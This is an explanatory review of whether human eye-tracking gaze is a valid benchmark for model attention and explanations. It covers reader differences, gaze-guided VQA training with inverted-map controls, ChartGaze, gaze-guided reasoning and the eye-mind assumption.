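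A coefficient of 0.52 from only five ranks could not be statistically significant, so Brandl and colleagues must have pooled more values, but they don't say which. It would be just significant with 15 pairs, which could have come from the five methods in each of the three training runs per model. But a method probably ranks similarly in all three runs, so the pairs would not be independent.

Noise in the recordings makes it harder to rank methods that perform similarly. Suppose two methods would correlate with perfectly measured gaze at 0.40 and 0.30. If noise halves both correlations, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, and a small sample is more likely to rank the methods in the wrong order. Averaging more readers would reduce this random error. But if the webcam assigns too much time to long words, the comparison will consistently favour methods that score long words highly.

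Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales but is useful where collecting rationales isn't feasible. Their results support using gaze to rule out very poor methods, but are weaker evidence for using it to choose among the better ones.

### Better comparisons and what marks leave out

OneStop allows a stronger test because it pairs laboratory gaze with marked evidence rather than marked answers. According to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), it has 486 questions, each answered by 20 people who saw the question before reading. Annotators marked the passage essential for each answer, on average 32 of a paragraph's 109 words. Two of each paragraph's three questions share a passage and the third has a different one, so researchers can compare gaze on the same words when they are evidence and when they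 aren't. This rules out word length as an explanation for any difference.

Collecting marks and reading records from the same people would also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) does this for people who choose the better of two model-written responses. They reveal the text with the mouse as they read, and give their preference and a rationale. The study found links between how people read and how much they agreed with other annotators.

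Gaze records contain information that marked answers don't. Brandl and colleagues found that people answered less accurately on texts they read for longer, with correlations between reading time and accuracy ranging from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. For hate speech, Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* that gaze offers clues to subjective judgement and uncertainty. Gaze may therefore be more useful as a supplement to rationales than as a replacement.

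### Which readers agree with the model?

So far, "human gaze" has mostly meant an average over readers. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) calculated the agreement separately for each reader and sentence. Native speakers of 13 languages read short encyclopedic texts in their own language. Nearly all the groups also read the same set of English texts, which were in a second language for everyone except the native English speakers.

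Brandl and Hollenstein compared relative fixation duration with first-layer attention in three multilingual models. The table shows rank correlations for some of the groups and two of the models.

| Readers' first language | mBERT, own language | mBERT, shared English texts | XLM-R, own language | XLM-R, shared English texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
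| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| German | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Dutch | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Italian | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Brandl and Hollenstein conclude that reading in a first language agrees less with model attention than reading in a second. This is true of the shared English texts, where native speakers scored 0.26 with mBERT and the other groups scored 0.30 to 0.34. But all 11 groups with a second-language score agreed with the model more when reading their own language. That comparison doesn't show the effect of fluency, because the languages and texts also differ. Brandl and Hollenstein attribute part of the difference between languages to word length, because readers skip fewer words in languages with long words, such as Finnish.

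Agreement with mBERT also varied with individual reading habits. Readers who skipped more words agreed less with the model (a correlation of −0.41 in their own language and −0.34 in English), and those who spent more time on the text agreed more (0.19 and 0.32). Readers who scored higher on an English vocabulary test agreed less on the shared English texts (−0.42). Brandl and Hollenstein's explanation is that careful readers spread their time over many words, as first-layer attention does, while skilled readers skip more. They found no meaningful effect of age or gender, but their participants were all university students, most of them under 30.

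Skipping could also lower the score for a statistical reason. The words a reader skips all tie at zero, and the ranking of the other words depends on fewer fixations, so that reader's data may agree less with *any* measure. Comparing each reader's data with word length and with other readers' data would show whether the effect is specific to the model.

### What the average reader hides

Averaging gaze across readers makes a model look closer to people than it is to any one reader. On the English part of GECO, a dataset of people reading a novel, mBERT's first-layer attention correlated with individual readers' gaze at only 0.26. Morger and colleagues' best scores reached about 0.5 against gaze averaged across readers of the same novel. The models weren't identical, but averaging probably explains much of the difference.

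The average can also differ from how every individual reader read the text. Readers don't all skip the same words, so a word that many people skipped can still have substantial reading time in the average. Explanation methods that spread importance widely will match this smooth average better than they match individual readers.

Averaging across readers removes stable differences between them as well as noise. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) scores second-language readers' English proficiency from their eye movements. Scores from one half of the passages had an average correlation of 0.93 with scores from the other half.

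The choice of readers can therefore change a result as much as the choice of model. On the shared English texts, mBERT scored 0.34 with Italian readers and XLM-R scored 0.35 with native English speakers. Comparing only these two scores would make the models look almost equally human-like. When both models are compared with the same readers, XLM-R scores higher in every group in the table, so the order of these models is much more stable than their scores.

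Comparisons can also depend on who is reading. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) found that people who scored high on cognitive tests were generally less sensitive to how predictable a word was. The reading times that the language models predicted were closest to those of readers with lower verbal intelligence. Adding readers' test scores improved the predictions in most cases.

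In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) trained small models on English and one other language, then used the models' surprisal to predict how people from different language backgrounds read English. Models trained on the reader's own first language generally predicted total reading time better than models trained on a different one. In regressions with both kinds of model, the matching model added significant information in 77.3% of comparisons and the non-matching model in 64.3%. The matching models had no such advantage in predicting first fixations.

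These bilingual models matched human reading more closely than an English-only model did, and their advantage was greatest for readers with intermediate English. For native English speakers the advantage was close to zero, so a researcher who tested only native speakers would see almost no reason to prefer the bilingual models.

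## Training models to look where people look, and the test with wrong maps

If people look at the evidence for an answer, training a model to rely on the same places should help it answer correctly. In 2019, two methods based on this idea raised accuracy on a difficult test of visual question answering by seven to ten points. A year later, other researchers repeated the training with deliberately wrong maps of where people look and got the same gains. Some current vision-language models also answer slightly better after training on human gaze, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the gaze itself.

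### HINT: matching the order of importance

VQA models can often guess an answer from the question alone. If the answer to about 40% of the questions beginning with "what sport" is "tennis", a model can do fairly well on them by always answering "tennis". This strategy scores poorly on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data in which answers that are common in the training questions are rare in the test questions.

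Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the VQA-HAT maps to make a model depend more on the picture. They had maps for about 6% of the VQA data. Qiao and colleagues had trained a model's attention weights towards human maps and gained only 0.15 points. HINT trains the model's gradient saliency instead. The model is the object-box version of UpDown, and the training has four steps:

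1. Calculate each box's human importance, which is the average of the human map inside the box divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it.
2. Calculate the network's sensitivity to each box by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features.
3. Find every pair of boxes that the two measures rank in opposite orders, and add the difference between the network's two sensitivities to the loss, the quantity that training reduces.
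4. Add the usual loss for wrong answers, multiplied by 10, so that the network still learns to answer.

Here is an invented example with two boxes and the question about the umbrella's colour.

| Box | Human map inside | Human map outside | Human importance | Network's sensitivity for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

People rank the umbrella first and the network ranks the face first, so this pair adds |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.3 to the loss. Training reduces this loss by raising the network's sensitivity to the umbrella or lowering its sensitivity to the face. Once the umbrella is ahead, even by 0.36 to 0.35, the pair adds nothing. HINT therefore corrects the order of the boxes but not the size of the gaps between their sensitivities.

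On VQA-CP, accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights, accuracy stayed about the same, at 39.37%. They attribute this to the layers after attention, which can ignore what the weights highlight. To check, they masked one box at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. This change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradient saliency and 0.10 with attention.

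HINT also brought the network's sensitivity closer to the human maps. In a model trained on the standard VQA v2 data, the rank correlation rose from −0.09 to 0.18 on test images. That is still low, but accuracy had improved too, so the result seemed to fit the theory.

### Self-Critical Reasoning: wrong answers from the right place

A model can also rely on the right region and still answer wrongly. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of a man eating a banana. Asked what he is eating, UpDown answered "hot dog", a more frequent answer in training, even though the banana was the region that influenced its answer. HINT can't correct this directly because it uses only the network's sensitivity for the correct answer.

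Wu and Mooney select six boxes that probably contain the evidence and use two losses. One penalises the network if any other box influences the correct answer more than the most influential of the six does. Unlike HINT, this loss doesn't require the network to copy the full human ranking.

The other loss applies to up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one. If the banana box has a sensitivity of 0.6 for "hot dog" and 0.4 for "banana", the penalty is 0.2, multiplied by a measure of how much the two answers differ in meaning. Answering "cattle" instead of "cow" therefore adds only a small penalty. This training reduced the share of test questions where sensitivity was higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one from 35.5% to 20.4%.

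| How Wu and Mooney chose the six boxes | Accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% |
| VQA-HAT maps | 49.17% |
| People's written explanations | 49.45% |
| Nouns in the question and answer | 48.47% |

The last row gives reason to doubt that the human maps were essential. Matching boxes to the nouns in the question and answer requires no human map, yet it produced a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 9.5 for the VQA-HAT maps. But the nouns often name the evidence, and the boxes matched to them included, on average, 54% of the boxes chosen with the maps. The result therefore shows that evidence chosen without human maps works nearly as well, but it doesn't show that wrong evidence would too.

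Another warning sign was that accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2% on VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies. Wu and Mooney call their results on this dataset competitive and write that the method at least does no harm. But if a model had learned to use the picture better, one would expect it to improve on these questions too.

### The same gain with wrong maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the maps had to be right. They trained UpDown with HINT and replaced each human importance score s with 1 − s, so that the regions people ignored became the most important. In the umbrella example, the face would score 0.67 and the umbrella 0.14. In other runs they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the training data. They also repeated Self-Critical Reasoning with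 right and wrong evidence, using written explanations instead of maps. Each result is the average of five runs.

| Extra training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
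| HINT, changing random maps | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, human explanations | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, inverted scores | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Penalty without any maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The differences between the human, inverted and random versions of HINT on the VQA-CP test were not statistically significant. This alone wouldn't prove that the versions are equally good, but human maps beat the inverted and random ones by at most 0.2 points, out of a total gain of 8.1. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something the versions have in common.

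Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, the most common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. Suppose the answer is "no" to 70 of 100 training questions and to 30 of 100 test questions. A model that always answers "no" gets 70% in training and 30% in the test. If some disturbance makes it guess "yes" or "no" at random, it gets 50% on both, so its test accuracy rises by 20 points although it still uses nothing from the picture.

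The results by question type fit this explanation. HINT with human maps raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and inverted maps raised it to 67.2%. On the large group of questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, accuracy barely changed, from 47.2% to 47.5% with human maps and 47.1% with inverted ones. Accuracy on the training questions fell by about ten points or more in every version of HINT.

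To test the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a penalty that uses no image regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on the VQA-CP test, slightly more than HINT with human maps. This is strong evidence that a model can make such gains without learning which parts of the image matter. It is less clear exactly how the penalty weakens the habit. If it has the same weight as the normal loss, it halves the ideal score for every answer, which leaves their order unchanged. The benefit probably comes from the disturbance during a short period of extra training.

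The standard VQA v2 data provide a further check, because learned answer frequencies remain useful there and weakening their influence should lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall in every row of the table. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small rise on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%, but they had continued training on all the questions. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small improvements when they trained on all the questions, and a decline when they used only the questions with maps, as they had for VQA-CP.

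### Human maps did change what the model relied on

The human maps did have some effect. After HINT training on VQA-CP, the network's sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.102 with the human maps, compared with 0.011 for the original model and −0.005 after training on inverted maps. Training on random maps gave 0.051 and 0.057, so about half of the improvement appeared without human information. For Self-Critical Reasoning, the inverted scores produced a higher correlation (0.058) than the correct ones (0.034).

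Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions. This was true of 29.8% of correct answers after HINT with human maps and 19.8% after Self-Critical Reasoning with human explanations. Both figures were higher than for the versions with wrong evidence. If an image has 36 boxes, as in Wu and Mooney's model, choosing one at random would succeed about 8% of the time. Human guidance therefore taught the network something about where the evidence is, but most of its correct answers still depended most on other regions.

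Better-looking saliency maps can also make a model seem more reasonable to people when its performance hardly changes. Selvaraju and colleagues retrained a captioning model with HINT, using object outlines in place of human attention maps. They showed 42 online workers saliency maps from the original and retrained models for the same correct captions. The workers found the retrained model more reasonable in 49.9% of the ratings and the original in 33.1%. The score on the standard measure of caption quality rose only from 0.90 to 0.92 on one version of the data and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on another.

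### Were the maps pointing at usable evidence?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual experiments give methods like HINT little chance to work. The VQA model receives only what an object detector has found, and the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it registers the red umbrella as a green kite. The human map still marks the right place, so HINT trains the model to derive "red" from features that indicate green. At test time, a model that relies on a misidentified object will probably answer wrongly, however well it has learned to find the evidence.

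In GQA, a dataset that lists the objects each question requires, the detector's output contained all the necessary information for only 30% of the training questions and about 27% of the test questions. Matching objects by location added to the problem, because it marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, properties and position. They filled in missing or wrong information in the training data but left the detector's output unchanged in the test data. The table shows accuracy on test questions for which the detector found everything needed, and whose answers have different frequencies from those in training. VisFIS, a 2022 method, combines several losses of this kind with additional altered training examples.

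| Method used with UpDown | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Training the attention weights | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

HINT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with the usual data but raised it by 1.6 with corrected data. Also with corrected data, VisFIS raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and training the attention weights, which had failed in 2019, raised it by 3.6. Correcting the data alone raised accuracy by 6.6 points, more than any of these methods added afterwards. The benefits did not all carry over to LXMERT, a transformer, where HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points even with corrected data and VisFIS raised it by 2.8.

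Reich and Schultz made a comparison close to the 2020 test, though they did not train with inverted or random maps. They kept the corrected training data and marked the relevant objects either by location alone or by location and content. The second, more precise marking raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8% for VisFIS and from 63.4% to 64.2% for HINT. This suggests that marking the right evidence can improve accuracy when the model's input contains that evidence.

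However, the marked objects in GQA come from annotations, not from records of where people looked. On a version of VQA-HAT, which has human attention maps, the same corrections brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz point out that the conditions were much less favourable. The image annotations used for the corrections cover only 80 kinds of object and no properties such as colour, and many questions require common sense. They therefore make a good case that the earlier experiments could have missed a benefit of correct evidence, but they don't show that human attention maps provide one or that the original eight-point gain came from such maps.

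The two sides agree that accuracy on VQA-CP is a poor test of whether a model uses the right evidence. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that UpDown answered 36% of the VQA-CP questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14% while relying on them.

The proposed test changes the description of the object a question asks about, for example from "cat" to "dog" or "bird", in the model's input and checks whether the answer changes too. UpDown answered only 16% of the altered examples correctly. After training on corrected data, again without any human maps, it reached 64%. Fewer than 4% of the altered examples received a correct answer without reliance on the relevant object, so this test makes guessing from the question much harder.

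### ChartGaze: training attention on eye movements

Researchers have since tried the idea on vision-language models, using eye trackers instead of computer mice. In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) recorded 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts, producing 4,638 gaze maps. They then trained four models to answer the questions, with and without an extra loss term that penalized mismatches between the models' attention and the students' gaze.

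The attention map is an average over all heads, all words of the text and the first few layers. For each position i, the loss compares the gaze value G_i with the attention value A_i, and averages the result over all N positions:

L = (1/N) × Σ (G_i − A_i)² / (1.1 − G_i)

The divisor gives more weight to places where people looked. It is 1.1 where gaze is zero and 0.1 where gaze is at its maximum of 1, so the same error counts 11 times as much at the most-viewed spot as at one nobody looked at.

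| Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and gaze | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.58% | 63.77% | 1.19 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.91% | 65.45% | 1.54 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.36% | 67.92% | 2.56 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.49% | 72.67% | 0.18 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last is not. Salamatian and colleagues suspect that ChartGemma had little left to learn because its developers had already trained it on more than 120,000 charts. On the 922 evaluation questions, the largest gain is about 24 more correct answers, and the gain for TinyLLaVA is about 11. Agreement with gaze rose much more. For InternVL2-8B, the Pearson correlation went from −0.02 to 0.42.

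The main experiments by Salamatian and colleagues include no run with inverted, random or shuffled gaze, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from human gaze or just from an added constraint on attention. The explanation from 2020 doesn't transfer directly, because the training and evaluation questions come from the same collection and the model doesn't have to unlearn answer habits that are reversed at evaluation. But other kinds of regularisation could still help. The gain for InternVL2-8B was largest, at 3.86 points, with only a quarter of the training data. Useful information from gaze could explain this, but so could regularisation, which also tends to help most when data are scarce.

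The results depended heavily on the details of the training. With three other ways of measuring the mismatch, TinyLLaVA's accuracy was only 60.4% to 62.4%, below the 62.6% it reached without gaze. A wider blur around each fixation raised the correlation with the gaze maps from 0.39 to 0.49, partly because broad maps are easier to match, but lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.5%, so closer agreement with people is evidently not enough to improve accuracy. The researchers mention only a training and a validation set, so they may have chosen the best settings on the same questions they used for the final results, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

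The researchers did test whether the model depends on the regions people looked at. When they masked those regions, InternVL2-8B lost 8.0 points after gaze training and 5.2 points after training on answers alone. However, the gaze-trained model also lost more when they masked all the other regions, 4.2 points against 2.5. Blurring gave a clearer result. With the viewed regions blurred, the gaze-trained model lost 7.1 points and the other model lost 4.3, while with the rest blurred, both lost only a little over one point. Gaze training therefore probably made the model depend more on what people had looked at, although these results don't show that the dependence produced the higher accuracy.

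ChartGaze would allow a strict control because many of its charts come with several questions. One could train a model on the gaze of people answering a different question about the same chart. Those maps would still cover the title, the axes and other prominent parts, so any advantage from using the correct question's maps would have to come from where people looked to answer that question.

### Learning from gaze in written reasoning

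Sarch and colleagues did include a control with shuffled gaze. They recorded the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects or searching detailed pictures. For each training trial, they gave the image, the question and the fixations to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which wrote a chain of reasoning with image coordinates. They removed examples that reached a wrong answer or contradicted themselves, and trained the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on the rest. At test time, the smaller model received only the image and the question.

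The earlier results came from the version with a step for every fixation and from GGR (Gaze-Guided Reasoner), in which the fixations were only suggestions. In another version, the larger model could leave out fixations but not add other places. A further version skipped the larger model's writing and combined the raw fixations with what participants had said aloud. A control version used no gaze data.

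| Training examples | Accuracy | Bits per fixation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Bits per fixation after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
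| Fixations as suggestions (GGR) | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |

Bits per fixation are measured against a uniform map as the baseline. Using one half of the human fixations to predict the other half scores 1.97 bits, or nearly four times the baseline probability. The best model scores 1.15 bits, or about 2.2 times the baseline probability.

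In the shuffled control, the larger model had to write a step for every fixation from a different trial. Agreement with gaze fell from 1.04 bits to 0.01, while accuracy went from 55.9% to 55.8%. Gaze from other trials would still show any general tendency to look at the centre, so the near-zero score suggests that centre bias explains little of the 1.04 bits.

GGR did raise accuracy, by 9.8 points over the original model. Most of this gain came from the larger model's reasoning, since the version without gaze gained 8.7 points. Human fixations added about 1.1 points. Sarch and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, but the stated error margins don't cover repeated training, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of this advantage. They also list a shuffled version of GGR, with 63.4% and 0.68 bits, but don't specify what they shuffled. If they shuffled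 the fixation lists, using the right gaze raised accuracy by about 1.9 points compared with the wrong gaze.

The reason a step for every fixation worked so much worse is less clear. Sarch and colleagues found that the model often re-examined the same things and got stuck in loops. People may look at something again because they have forgotten it, a limitation the model doesn't share. But some of the 9.4-point difference from GGR could come from the procedure, because the larger model wrote these examples in three stages and wrote the GGR examples and those without gaze in one. The version with a selection of fixations also used three stages and still scored 6.9 points higher than the version with every fixation, so requiring a step for every fixation probably caused much of the difference.

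### Closer to human gaze without training on it

After this training on examples, Sarch and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward. Correct answers made up 95% of the reward and the required format 5%. The reward did not include gaze, but agreement with gaze rose from 0.84 to 1.15 bits for GGR and from 0.71 to 0.99 for the version without gaze. In the version with a step for every fixation, agreement hardly changed from its starting value of 1.04.

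So a model can move closer to human gaze just by learning to answer correctly, probably because people and models need some of the same evidence, such as a chart's legend or each object to be counted. Part of the increase comes from GGR's points covering more of the picture. The share of human fixations near one of these points rose from 41.9% to 60.2%, while the share of points near a human fixation stayed at about 84%.

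Reinforcement learning also removed GGR's accuracy advantage, as both it and the version without gaze reached 68.8%. GGR's reasoning remained somewhat better connected to the image. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model the researchers used as a judge, rated 84.1% of GGR's sampled points as on or near the thing the text described, compared with 79.8% for the version without gaze. As with HINT in 2020, human data improved the match between the model and the evidence more clearly than it improved the model's answers.

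### How far the two controls agree

In both control experiments, replacing the correct human data with wrong data lowered agreement with people but barely changed accuracy. Higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at the task, and if accuracy does rise, human guidance may not be the cause.

But the controls support different conclusions about the training itself. In 2020 the gain was eight points, and wrong maps reproduced nearly all of it. In 2026 the version whose gaze Sarch and colleagues shuffled had gained only 0.4 points over the original model, so there was almost no gain for wrong gaze to reproduce. The 2026 control shows that correct fixations didn't help when the model had to explain every one, but not that GGR's gain was regularisation. The comparison with the version without gaze is consistent with a small real benefit.

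The two studies also changed different things inside the model. HINT acts on the gradients that link image regions to the answer, so wrong maps should at least push the network towards relying on the wrong places. Sarch and colleagues trained the model to write down coordinates, and a model can write irrelevant coordinates while its answer depends on the right part of the image. That could be why accuracy held up when agreement with gaze fell almost to zero. Testing this would require masking the places the model names and checking whether its answers change.

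## Whether where people look shows what a model should use

Anyone who uses gaze as a standard for models has to assume that people look at what they are mentally processing, and that what they process is the evidence for the answer. Reading researchers have debated the first assumption for more than 40 years. Even if it always held, gaze would show only what people process, which can include a long name they struggle to read or a face they glance at while searching for an umbrella.

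### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published a theory of reading based on how long people's eyes stay on each word. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) describes and criticises its two main assumptions. Under the eye-mind assumption, a reader processes only the word she is looking at. Under the immediacy assumption, she does all the processing she can before moving on, even if she has to guess. In "The old train the young", for example, she will probably take "old" as describing a train and have to correct herself later.

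If both assumptions hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time they spend processing it. The theory fitted Just and Carpenter's data well. Properties such as a word's frequency and number of syllables explained 72% of the variation in gaze durations averaged over 14 readers.

Sood and colleagues cite this theory when they assume a strong relationship between fixations, attention and comprehension, and they treat their recordings of people reading film plots as a gold standard. Hooge and colleagues are more cautious and count the eye-mind assumption among the more disputed ways of using eye movements to measure something. They also quote a weaker version from the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that eyes and attention are in the same place most of the time, except when attention moves ahead to where the eyes will land next.

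### Attention without looking, and looking without attention

People can attend to something without looking at it. According to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (2020), the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study this systematically. In a darkened room, he kept his eyes on a pinhole of light and found that he could direct his attention elsewhere. In *Attention and the detection of signals* (1980), Posner, Snyder and Davidson found that people detect a signal better when they know where it will appear, and concluded that shifts of attention are not closely tied to the system that moves the eyes.

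Readers also take in words they never look at directly, even though these words get a reading time of zero. *Early parafoveal semantic integration in natural reading* (2024) measured the brain's response to one word in each sentence that flickered 60 times a second, while people were still looking at the word before it. The response was weaker if the flickering word didn't fit the sentence, and the difference appeared within 100 milliseconds of the eyes landing on the previous word, so readers must have picked up some of the flickering word's meaning before looking at it.

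Sara Milligan and Elizabeth Schotter found strong brain responses to words that made no sense in their sentence, even when readers skipped them. Garcia reports in *How eye movements and brain activity shape reading comprehension* that readers decide to skip a word before they have fully recognised it. A skip therefore doesn't show that the reader found the word unimportant. In "The film is not good", someone might skip "not" and still understand that the verdict is negative.

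Pictures pose a similar problem because people recognise scenes so quickly. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which images follow one another at a single spot. People can easily tell whether a particular object or scene was among them. With letters they are almost perfect even when each appears for 10 milliseconds and the next follows 90 milliseconds later, which leaves no time to move the eyes. These experiments only test the spot people are looking at, but people can also see large shapes and colours at the blurry edge of their vision. Someone asked "Is this a kitchen?" may know the answer from the layout of the room and then spend three seconds looking at the cook. The gaze map would highlight the cook, even though the person could have answered without seeing him.

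People can look at something without taking it in. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who are counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. *Maps of Visual Importance* (Wang and Alexa, 2017) cites a repetition of the experiment with an eye tracker, in which viewers looked at the gorilla for a considerable time and whether they noticed it did not depend on how they looked at it.

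Readers' minds also wander while their eyes keep moving over the text. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite an estimate that this happens during 20% to 40% of reading. Researchers can't easily remove these episodes from a dataset, because studies disagree on whether readers spend more or less time on individual words when their minds wander, and programs that detect mind wandering from eye movements have been right only 59% to 74% of the time.

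### Long looks can mark difficulty

How long people look at a word depends a lot on how hard it is to process. For example, if people read "The otolaryngologist said it wasn't cancer" to answer the question "Was it cancer?", most will probably spend longest on "otolaryngologist", but the answer depends on "wasn't". A model that gave most of the importance to "wasn't" would be using the right evidence but would match their reading times poorly.

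Rare words are often both difficult and informative, so reading time alone doesn't show whether a reader looked at a word because it was hard to process or because it provided evidence. In *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading*, Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 1.5 million words from 104 readers. They found that how easily people could process a word strongly affected how long they looked at it, but not whether they skipped it. Skips and long looks therefore have partly different causes, but relative fixation duration combines them in one number.

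People sometimes look at a word for a long time for reasons unrelated to that word. In *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes* (2004), Anderson, Bothell and Douglass had people learn facts that linked persons to locations, such as a doctor to a park. In a later memory test, people looked longer when they had learned many facts about the person or the location, because retrieving the right one took longer. But when only the doctor had many facts, looks at the park lengthened just as much as looks at the doctor. The results fitted a model in which memory retrieval runs independently of the eyes, so a long look at "park" could reflect time spent retrieving facts about the doctor.

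Part of the effect of word length on gaze duration may not reflect thinking. Kliegl and colleagues point out that if the eye lands near one end of a long word, the letters at the other end are blurred and the reader often needs another fixation to see them. They also describe a simulation that placed fixations on a text almost at random, using only the typical distances between fixations. Long words received more time because they are bigger targets. The correlation between word length and gaze duration was 0.47 when averaged over two simulated readers and 0.77 when averaged over eight.

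This matters for the comparisons with language models because most of those comparisons use reading times averaged over a dozen or more people. Word length often matched those times more closely than the models' scores did, and the simulation suggests that some of this match would remain even if the readers understood nothing. Kliegl and colleagues therefore recommend testing an effect against the result for randomly placed fixations instead of against zero.

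### What people looked at and what they remembered

Wang and Alexa tried to separate the places people look at from the places that matter to them. They showed 100 photographs to 30 people for five seconds each. After each photograph, people looked at a grey screen for five seconds and recalled the picture. During recall, people's eyes tend to return to roughly where things had been. Wang and Alexa corrected for distortions in these remembered positions and kept only the original fixations that had a counterpart during recall.

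With strict filtering, the most-viewed spot moved by more than four degrees of visual angle in about 40% of the pictures. Mirrors, horizons, illegible text and unimportant bright objects had attracted many fixations but lost importance after filtering. People in the pictures remained important only when they contributed much to the scene. Wang and Alexa suggest that viewers either failed to make sense of the places the filter removed or recognised them and found them unimportant.

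The 40% figure is rough. Wang and Alexa acknowledge that strict filtering may add noise, and removing fixations at random would also shift the peak in some pictures. They analysed only the 14 people whose eye movements during recall best resembled their eye movements during viewing. They also had no independent measure of importance to check the filtered maps against.

People also don't necessarily remember the parts of an image they would need to answer a question about it. In one photograph, an exit sign attracted many fixations but lost importance in the filtered map. If the question had been "Where is the way out?", the sign would have been the most important thing in the picture. Whether a region is evidence depends on the question, so a record of people looking freely can't show what a model should use to answer one. Gaze recorded during the task is better, but much of it still resembles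 gaze recorded without a task or with a different question.

### One sharp spot and a whole picture at once

People see sharply only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they have to move their eyes to see the rest of a scene clearly. In *Eye Movements*, Hayhoe (2026) describes each movement as the outcome of a decision with benefits and drawbacks. People therefore look where they expect to find something they don't know or can't make out without looking at it directly.

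A vision-language model usually receives all the patches of a picture at once, and a transformer such as BERT receives all the words of a sentence at once. Neither has to spend a quarter of a second on one part before processing the next. Models have other limits, such as the resolution of the input image or, in left-to-right language models, the inability to attend to later words. These differ from the eye's limits, so there is no reason to expect models and people to show the same pattern of attention, even if they use the same evidence.

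Suppose someone takes three seconds to find an umbrella in a crowded street and name its colour, making three fixations a second. If the first seven of her nine fixations go to faces, bags and a shop sign, only two, or 22%, land on the umbrella. A model that used only the umbrella would not match the other 78%, even though she and the model got the answer from the same place.

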